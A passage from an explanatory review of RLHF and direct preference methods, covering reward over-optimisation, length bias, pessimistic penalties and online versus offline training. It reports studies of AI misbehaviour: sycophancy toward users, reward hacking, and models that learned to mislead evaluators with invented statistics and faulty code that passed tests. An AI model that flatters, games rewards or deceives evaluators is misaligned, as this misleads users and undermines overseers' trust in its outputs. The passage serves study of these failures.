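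As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models typically did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and at the largest size it hardly over-optimised.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when the win rate judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls without establishing the exact formula.

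The cause is probably different from that in RLHF. In RLHF, the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. In DPO, the loss does not control how much probability goes to responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues saw the effect in a small simulation, where they trained a network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods lowered the probability of both sequences and raised that of some sequences outside the data.

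It is also hard to tell from the training data when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, how often the policy's implicit reward ranked pairs correctly had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. For IPO the relation was weak, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

### Longer responses

Researchers have studied bias toward longer outputs more than any other reward model error. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model had learned a stronger bias toward length than that of the people whose judgements it was trained to predict.

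Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward improvement from PPO comes from longer responses. They sorted responses from before and after training into 20-token length groups and calculated how much the average reward rose within the groups. Any remaining gain came from a shift towards longer responses. They did this for 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets.

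| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average length before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human labellers | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on a website | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | Generated automatically | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a simple rule that gave the highest reward to responses of a target length. A simulated judge, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting responses to the supervised model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, using the learned reward models had almost no benefit beyond that of rewarding length.

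Even if the judge favours long responses, that cannot be the whole explanation. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave longer text than the length rule on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of the time, respectively. The length rule also did worse on those two datasets without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out padding and repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Longer answers can be better, and the results do not show that the extra length was worthless.

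To control length on WebGPT, they balanced the comparisons so that the longer response no longer usually won. This removed the correlation between score and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked on RLCD, though it lowered the win rate somewhat. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward at all. Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction for DPO did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

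### The KL penalty and early stopping

Common remedies try to get more out of the labels developers already have. The simplest is to optimise less, by strengthening the KL penalty or stopping training earlier.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has much the same effect as early stopping. They ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty. When they added one, the policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, as it would have if training had stopped early, but the gold score at any given divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

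Optimising less also gives up real improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty on WebGPT, the average response shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated judge preferred the new responses to those from standard PPO only 45% of the time.

The developer also has to know where the peak is, and the reward model cannot show this because its score keeps rising. Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's β by collecting new human ratings of the results, though they did not use these ratings as training data.

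Aouad and colleagues propose a rule for choosing how far to optimise that needs no further judgements. In their model, the most useful KL divergence for a policy is about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller divergence leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks following the reward model's errors. They tested the underlying scaling law on best-of-n sampling and by reweighting stored samples to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy. The rule may not carry over to PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

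### Ensembles and pessimism

A reward model gives a response a single score, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Developers can estimate this with an ensemble of several reward models, trained on the same comparisons but starting from different random weights. They then use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. If five models score a response 8, 5, 1, 0 and −3, the lowest score is −3, so the policy isn't rewarded for producing it.

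An ensemble works only if its models make different mistakes. The models learned from the same comparisons, so if those comparisons favour long answers and D is very long, all five may overrate it. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Thomas Coste and others and by Jacob Eisenstein and others as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and others conclude in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring, since every model has to score every response.

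Ensembles are one form of pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under the lowest rewards consistent with the data. Suppose the estimated rewards for responses A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 8. Labellers have compared A, B and C often enough that the first three estimates are accurate to within 0.2, but D's could be off by 10. The lower bounds are then −0.2, 0.8, 1.8 and −2, so C is the best choice. The pessimistic policy's only possible mistake about D is to miss a good response, because it never gives much probability to a response that might be terrible.

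Pessimism can work even if the data cover only one good policy, but the lower bound it uses is hard to calculate for a language model. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, most earlier methods either relied on assumptions that language models do not satisfy or were impractical to run as the theory required.

### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues propose a simpler way to apply pessimism. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it depends only on the logarithm of the change in probability. In the previous section's example, training with β = 1 made D about 516 times as likely. Each time the policy produces D, the KL penalty is log 516, or 6.2, which is less than D's lead of 8 over A. A chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself, which is 516.

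The ratio is also the right quantity to penalise, because its average over the policy's responses is the square of the coverage coefficient that limits how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. The penalty is therefore largest where the reward model's accuracy on its training data guarantees the least about its accuracy on the policy's responses.

Huang and colleagues apply this to DPO by changing one line. DPO uses β log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Their method, χPO, uses β(z + log z), with a cap on extreme values. This corresponds to using the chi-squared and KL penalties together. If rewards span a range R, a KL penalty alone lets the best policy raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 10 and β = 1, the limits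 are about 22,000 and 11.

The table shows the best policies for the four responses, using the same faulty scores throughout.

| Penalty | β | Probability of D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference model) | – | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| KL | 1 | 51.6% | −0.38 |
| KL | 2 | 3.4% | 0.92 |
| KL and chi-squared | 1 | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.25 | 2.5% | 1.60 |

The KL penalty alone cannot raise the average above 0.93 at any strength. Any penalty strong enough to suppress D also stops the policy from moving from A to C, where the scores are correct. The chi-squared penalty suppresses D but still allows this move, because C needs only a modest increase in probability.

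Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their four-response example, the data cover one decent response well but don't show which of two rare responses is excellent and which is worthless. No method can learn this from the data, but a method can avoid strongly favouring either rare response. With n comparisons, their method falls short of the decent response by about 1/√n. DPO can strongly favour the worthless response if β is small, and it learns too little if β is large. Over-optimisation therefore comes partly from missing information and partly from algorithms that don't account for what is missing.

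The drawback is that the policy also rarely produces uncommon responses that really are good. If D had deserved its score of 8, a policy trained with the KL penalty at β = 1 would have produced it about half the time, but one trained with the combined penalty at β = 0.25 would have done so only 2.5% of the time. The best β also depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to determine it from the data. Their guarantee also assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so labellers may be inconsistent but not systematically wrong.

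### When labellers prefer the worse answer

Labellers can be systematically wrong. The gap between a response's score and its real value to the user has two parts:

score − real value = (score − labellers' valuation) + (labellers' valuation − real value).

This section has so far covered only the first part. Gao and colleagues exclude the second part from their experiments by design, because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines true quality. They acknowledge this and give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

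Labellers can notice when optimisation has exploited errors in the reward model. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, they saw that the over-optimised summaries were bad. But if the labellers' own judgements are mistaken, their approval rises along with the reward model's score, and the evaluation wrongly indicates success.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is one likely result. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested an incorrect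 answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons to see whether labellers had encouraged this. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict the labeller's choice. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of a win. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers thus rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, which gives the policy conflicting incentives when the user is wrong.

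This does not prove that comparisons cause sycophancy. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each available stage of training in five families of open models. Pretrained models seldom dropped an answer because a user objected. Every model with further training did so to some extent, including those with only supervised fine-tuning, so demonstrations probably contribute to sycophancy too.

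Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the second error more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known correct answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

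| Task and reward | Change in approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, but the models became better at persuading people. When answering questions, they made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. Faulty programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas before training they had usually failed the first test.

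After the models were trained, evaluators still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The size of the effect may depend on the time limits, since people without a time limit had worked out the correct answers to the same questions. More time, better tools or more expert labellers might well reduce it.

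Better coverage would not fix this problem. Even if labellers working under the same conditions had compared every response the trained policy could write, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still give the invented statistics a high score.

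## Does sampling from the current model help when the labels are fixed?

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Yet policies trained on new responses scored by such a model have usually performed better than policies trained directly on the comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) list academic, industrial and open-source comparisons of the two methods that found this, and ask why it happens.

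### Why the advantage is surprising

Let W stand for what people want, D for the stored comparisons and r̂ for a reward model fitted to them. People influence r̂ only through D. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

I(W; r̂) ≤ I(W; D),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The same limit holds for any scores that r̂ assigns to new responses. Both the reward model and the policy also have knowledge from pretraining, but if they start from the same weights, this gives neither an advantage.

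In most reinforcement learning, acting helps because it returns a real reward from the environment. Here, sampling from the current model returns only a score from the learned reward model, r̂. Swamy and colleagues point out that, with unlimited computing power, one could calculate the best policy for r̂ without sampling at all.

The inequality limits how much information is available, but not how easily a learner can use it. A half-finished Sudoku has the same solution as the original puzzle but takes less work to complete. Similarly, new samples or the reward model might make the information already in the data easier to use.

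### One loss, stored or new responses

Comparing DPO with PPO cannot settle the matter, because the two differ in their loss function as well as in their responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, therefore used the IPO loss for both kinds of training. For one pair it is

[ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) − 1/(2β) ]².

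(The paper's main text prints the last term as β/2, but the general formula in its appendix gives 1/(2β), which also fits its description of β as the strength of regularisation.) The loss sets a target for the difference between the two log ratios, which is 5 at the researchers' default of β = 0.1. In the DPO example earlier, the log ratios were +2 and −3, so the IPO loss would already be zero, while DPO would keep pushing them apart. If the difference reached 7, IPO would push it back towards 5.

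The experiment used four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A gold model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the pairs in place of human labellers. The policies had 770 million parameters. In the offline runs, they trained on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a reward model of the same size first learned from those pairs, then chose the better of two new responses from the current policy at each step. The labels were fixed in both cases.

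Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model, so that a policy would not look better just because it had been optimised more. They used the gold model to compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger on the summarisation and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. Both online and offline policies eventually became over-optimised.

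The researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one setting online, so better tuning is unlikely to explain the online results. However, runs with equal divergence did not necessarily use equal computation, because online training also required fitting a reward model and generating responses.

### Replaying the online data in a different order

New samples may help simply because they cover more kinds of response. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had produced, with the reward model's labels, and trained a fresh policy on the saved pairs. Training on them in their original order reproduces the online run, since the same starting model takes the same steps. They then shuffled the pairs, which kept the prompts, responses and labels the same, but the pairs no longer matched what the policy was producing when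 it learned from them.

Shuffling the data removed most of the advantage. With IPO, the shuffled data did little better than the original offline pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Responses therefore don't have to come from the current policy, but it helps if they come from a recent one.

This is the best evidence in the study that sampling during training matters in itself, but the result depends on the loss. The researchers repeated the test with a loss that fine-tunes the policy only on the better response in each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of the three datasets reported, but the shuffled data now did about as well as the online data, so coverage could explain online training's advantage in that case. Policy size also mattered. As policies grew from 770 million to 11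 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled data narrowed considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed much more slowly.

### Better data and better classifiers

Another possible explanation is that the stored responses are too poor to learn from. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with a strong policy from the end of an online run and labelled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the supervised model. In theory, offline training should improve on the policy that generated the data, but only if that policy could have generated any response, and a highly trained policy generates a narrow range.

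They also varied where the two responses in a pair came from. Pairing a response from the supervised model with one from an online policy at 800 steps worked better than pairing responses from online policies at 800 and 4,000 steps. The original pairs, which resembled the supervised model's responses because it had trained on them, were hard to improve on. It mattered more that the responses were close to the policy's starting point than that they were high in quality or differed greatly from each other.

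The researchers then considered whether offline policies perform worse because they are worse at telling good responses from bad ones. A DPO or IPO policy contains an implicit reward, so it can classify pairs. The separate reward models classified more accurately, reaching 70% to 90% on their training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little relation to response quality. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones, even though they classified less than half of the stored pairs correctly.

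A policy can rank two responses correctly and still generate worse answers than a policy that ranks them wrongly, because ranking depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses. Suppose the reference model gives a decent response and a poor one 10% each. A policy that gives them 1% and 0.1% ranks them correctly, whatever it does with the other 98.9%. A policy that gives them 0.1% and 0.2% ranks them wrongly, but it may be much better if the remaining 99.7% goes to excellent answers. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the preferred stored responses became less probable under every method, most of all in offline training.

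The reward model's accuracy may still matter, because this test only relates a policy's own accuracy to the quality of its writing. It doesn't examine whether a separate reward model's accuracy is related to the quality of the policy trained on it.

The experiments gave little support to either of the two remaining explanations. Replacing the contrastive loss with plain fine-tuning on preferred responses did not generally remove the gap, and larger policies did not close it. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamentally important, though they say that repeatedly refreshing an offline dataset could provide much of the same benefit.

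### When the reward model should make no difference

Swamy and colleagues find that conclusion incomplete because it leaves out how samples labelled by a reward model could help. They first describe conditions under which such samples shouldn't help. If the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, and training always finds the exact optimum, then fitting a reward model and running DPO are the same problem. The best reward model therefore equals the DPO policy's implicit reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The DPO policy is by construction the best policy for that reward, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy.

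The result holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. (Swamy and colleagues define the reward class slightly differently, so their version with a reference model also requires the policy class to contain the unrestricted optimum.) If online training does better in practice, at least one of the conditions must not hold.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues think the difference lies in what each model has to learn. Judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

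A language model faces a similar difficulty because it writes one token at a time. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the reference model might continue, and then rescales. Suppose a user asks for a date, and a response earns 2 if the date is right and 0 otherwise. The reference model gets it right 60% of the time after opening with "In" and 10% of the time after opening with "Perhaps". At β = 1, the multipliers for the two opening words are

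0.6 × e² + 0.4 = 4.83 and 0.1 × e² + 0.9 = 1.64.

The policy should therefore roughly triple the probability of "In" relative to "Perhaps". A reward model doesn't need to learn these probabilities because it only has to check the date.

The reward model and the policy may be networks of the same size, so size does not explain why one should need less data than the other. Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Fitting a reward model then tends to find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning finds a policy that is optimal for it. Together, these two steps search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Sampling helps turn the reward into a policy but adds no new information.

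### Tests on Reddit summaries

The experiments used the Pythia models, with DPO's loss throughout. For online training, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. The reward model had the same starting weights and comparisons as the offline policy. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

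| Experiment | Supervised model | Offline DPO | Online DPO from the supervised model | Online DPO from the offline DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 26.2% | 49.7% | 56.1% | 59.3% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 30.5% | 54.9% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| 1.4 billion, pairs written by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o | – | 56.8% | 58.8% | 65.2% |
| 1.4 billion, two-word summaries | 6.3% | 21.9% | – | 23.2% |

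In the first two experiments, online training from the supervised model gained about six points over offline DPO for the same number of training steps. A second pass of offline DPO raised the smaller model's win rate only to 52.2%. With 600 test posts, the choice of posts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about two points, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The March 2025 version of the paper by Swamy and colleagues also reports a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points as the number of comparisons varied, but the later version omits that experiment.

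In these online runs, the starting policy generated all its responses in one batch before training. A policy can therefore benefit from a reward model without the constantly updated samples that Tang and colleagues emphasise.

Swamy and colleagues also tested rival explanations. If extra samples made the training problem easier to solve, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates by only about half a point. If the KL penalty were the whole explanation, online training should not have won here, since both methods used the same form of regularisation. (In Song and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty on new samples to DPO had also closed only part of the gap with PPO.)

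The experiment with GPT-4o's labels was meant to test whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The pairs now came from a single model, but another round of sampling from the DPO policy still brought a large gain, which counts against that idea. However, offline DPO reached 56.8%, close to the 58.8% from the first round of online training. This would be expected if much of the usual disadvantage of offline data came from how it differs from the starting policy's own responses. The test is imperfect because GPT-4o was now both labeller and judge.

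Comparisons of reward models more directly support the idea that judging is easier. On held-out comparisons, the separate 1.4-billion-parameter reward model gave the labeller's choice a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. These figures partly reflect how confident each model is. Picking the best of up to 25 summaries is a more informative test because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the separate reward model again did best. A reward model much smaller than the policy could also be used to pick summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. However, choosing among 25 is light optimisation, and Gao and colleagues found that the size of the reward model matters more under heavier optimisation.

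### Removing the difference between judging and writing

If online training helps because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is not easier. Two-word summaries require little planning, so the policy and the reward should be about equally hard to learn. On these summaries, online training added only 1.3 points to offline DPO, compared with 9.6 points on full summaries.

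In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one reference summary that the models could not see. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online training 0.352 and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover them better. A reward model that is not given the reference summary probably learns ROUGE-L poorly, and optimising a poor reward would not help under any explanation. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others. They predict that the gap will grow on tasks that need longer planning and disappear with unlimited comparisons, but tested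 neither prediction.

### The weaker model can decide the winner

Shi and colleagues give a similar explanation for why policies are harder to fit. The policy's token probabilities combine the true reward with the reference model's likely continuations, so a reward that depends on a few features may correspond to a policy that depends on many. But a separate reward model can make results worse if it is too weak to represent the true reward, as described earlier.

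They also analyse an online form of DPO. When the reward model and the policy are equally limited, RLHF and offline DPO produce equally good policies, and online DPO can outperform both. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO may be no better than offline DPO, and RLHF can outperform both. However, their online DPO receives fresh labels that follow people's true preferences on its new responses, so its advantage in the first case does not show that sampling helps when the labels are fixed.

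Shi and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a dataset about safe responses, using another trained model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, probably because this reward model was the more limited of the two. Separately, they fitted reward models and DPO policies to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, and the reward models learned preferences better when data were scarce.

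This helps explain the results of earlier experiments comparing DPO and PPO. DPO outperformed PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 experiments. In 2024, Xu and others tuned PPO more carefully and found it stronger than DPO on Llama models, and Ivison and others found that PPO could outperform DPO on Tülu 2 models. Shi and colleagues attribute the change partly to the reward models. They describe the 2023 reward model as relatively weak, Xu and others' reward signal as perfect, and Ivison and others' reward model as good. A perfect reward contains information that the stored comparisons lack, so Xu and others' result provides little evidence about whether sampling helps when the labels are fixed. These experiments also changed the loss along with the source of the responses, so they don't isolate the effect of sampling.

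### Using the reward model without new responses

If a separate reward model learns preferences better, a policy might benefit from its judgement even without sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with a method called DP3O. It first fits a reward model to the stored comparisons. The reward model then returns to the same pairs and estimates the probability p̂ that people would prefer the response the labeller chose. DPO treats that choice as certain, while DP3O trains the policy's implicit preference towards

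t = α + (1 − α) p̂,

where α sets the weight of the original label. This is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Suppose p̂ is 0.7 and α is 0.5, so that t is 0.85. If the policy's implicit reward gives the chosen response a 62% chance of winning, both methods raise that probability, DPO with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 and DP3O with a strength proportional to 0.85 − 0.62 = 0.23. Once the probability reaches 90%, DPO still raises it, while DP3O lowers it. A narrow preference therefore affects the policy less than a clear one, although the stored data record both as simple wins.

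Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's dialogue data, with a larger reward model as the simulated labeller and judge. Iterative DPO fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, then used it to label new responses over three rounds. The researchers also flipped some of the original labels at random. Each win rate is the average of two, one against the supervised model and one against the preferred responses in the data.

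| Method | Win rate, no flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

The paper calls DP3O's performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, but without flipped labels DP3O closes only half of the gap. About half of the online advantage therefore came from the reward model's judgement of stored responses, with no new samples. The other half might come from judging new responses, from training on the policy's own responses, or from both.

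Softer labels alone do not explain the benefit. Methods that reduce confidence in every label by the same amount did worse than plain DPO here, and replacing the separate reward model with a DPO policy's implicit reward made DP3O worse. Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels. The implicit reward could memorise them completely but the separate reward model could not, which is consistent with the idea that a separate model tends to learn simpler patterns. That result may depend on the training settings, since Ouyang and colleagues' first reward model did overfit.

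Flipping labels reversed the ranking of the two leading methods. Iterative DPO treats the reward model's choices among new responses as certain, so the policy learns the reward model's mistakes. With 45% of the labels flipped, the policy became much worse than the supervised model it started from. Sampling from the current model relies more on the reward model, so it helps only if the reward model is good enough.

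### Which explanations fit together

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A separate reward model can learn preferences more accurately from the same comparisons. New samples then let the policy learn from that model's scores for responses missing from the data. They also let a KL penalty detect when the policy moves probability outside the data, as in Song and colleagues' theory of coverage. If the samples come from a recent policy, each training step may be more useful, because it uses responses that the policy actually gives.

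Neither the reward model's simplicity nor continual sampling seems to explain the whole advantage. With IPO, shuffling the reward model's labelled data removed most of the advantage, though it should have done little harm if simplicity were the only cause. Swamy and colleagues gained six points from a single batch of responses, and DP3O also produced a gain, which continual sampling alone can't explain.

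An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the source of the responses and the source of the labels independently, while keeping the loss, starting model and number of pairs fixed. For each explanation, the table gives the expected gain over ordinary offline DPO if that explanation alone were correct.

| Responses | Labels | If better judgement explains the advantage | If on-policy sampling explains it |
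|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Separate reward model | Some gain | No gain |
| From the current policy | Separate reward model | Large gain | Large gain |
| From the current policy | Frozen implicit reward of a DPO policy | Little or no gain | Large gain |
| From the current policy, saved and shuffled | Separate reward model | Large gain | Little gain |

Existing studies each cover part of this comparison, but none ran all four combinations together. Zhang and colleagues found a gain from relabelling stored pairs, and Tang and colleagues found that shuffling hurts with one loss but not with another. There is only weak evidence on the frozen implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues improved a DPO policy's summaries by using a DPO reward to select among them, though selecting with a separate reward model worked significantly better. On present evidence, better judgement probably accounts for a substantial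 part of the advantage, and the value of continual sampling depends on the loss and the size of the policy.

### Small models and simulated judges

Most of this evidence comes from policies with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues tested policies with up to 11 billion and found that the reasons for the gap seemed to change with size. Zhang and colleagues tested DP3O on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. It beat DPO by 2.5 and 1.1 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 and tied with it on MT-Bench, but their main benchmark comparison did not include iterative DPO. None of these experiments shows how large the gap would be for a current frontier model.

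Another weakness is that Tang and colleagues use a gold model in place of human judges. It belongs to the same family as the policies and reward models, so a reward model may learn its preferences more easily than people's. The gold model also gives the same answer every time, whereas human labellers often disagree. Disagreement among people isn't the same as randomly flipped labels, but the results with flipped labels show that label quality can determine whether sampling helps or hurts. To find out which happens with human preferences, researchers would have to fit the reward model to human comparisons and have people judge the final responses.

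## Collecting new comparisons as the model changes

A fixed reward model can score every response that a policy generates during training, but people are needed to identify wrong scores. They provide this correction by labeling the current policy's responses while training continues.

The earlier example with four responses shows why the source of the compared responses matters. The reward model overrated response D so badly that training raised D's share from 0.1% of responses to about 52%. Suppose labellers now compare pairs written by the trained policy. About half the pairs will set D against A, B or C. The reward model gives D a 99.8% chance of beating C, but with D's true reward of −2, labellers will choose C 98% of the time. A few dozen labels would expose the mistake. If labellers had instead compared another hundred pairs from the reference model, D would have had about an 18% chance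 of appearing even once.

Once developers refit the reward model on fresh labels, the policy no longer gains by producing response D. The policy may then learn to produce another response that the new reward model overrates, so one round of fresh labels may not be enough. Fresh labels also don't correct for labellers' mistakes, such as accepting invented statistics.

### Early experiments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of new clips throughout training, most heavily at the start.

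The researchers also tested a version that collected all the labels at the beginning of training. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agents sometimes behaved oddly. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. A program with access to the game's real score supplied the labels, so human error cannot explain the result. But the test was harsher than most language model training because the early clips came from an agent that had learned almost nothing, whereas a fine-tuned language model already writes sensible answers for people to compare.

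Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made a similar comparison using text and human labellers. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise. Labellers picked the best of four responses. In the online version, labellers judged the current policy's responses throughout training, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, labellers judged only the original model's responses. Other labellers then judged which of the two resulting policies was better.

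| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vividly descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives the online share for Reddit summaries as 71%, but its table of results gives 64%. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that online collection made no difference on the style tasks because a model needs very little data to learn style. The advantage on summaries is less certain than it looks, because training runs varied a good deal and human labels were too expensive to repeat them many times. On Reddit posts, for example, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

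In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected fresh labels on a larger scale. Workers talked to models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. About once a week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and had workers talk to that policy. They did this because the reward models were least reliable at high scores, where there were few comparisons.

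The data came from three sources: the initial models, best-of-n sampling with an early reward model, and policies from the weekly rounds. The final reward model rated the responses from each source higher than those from the one before. Its accuracy in predicting workers' choices was 74% on the first source, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. The later data contained more pairs of good answers, which are harder to tell apart than a good answer and a bad one, so the drop in accuracy doesn't mean that fresh labels damaged the reward model.

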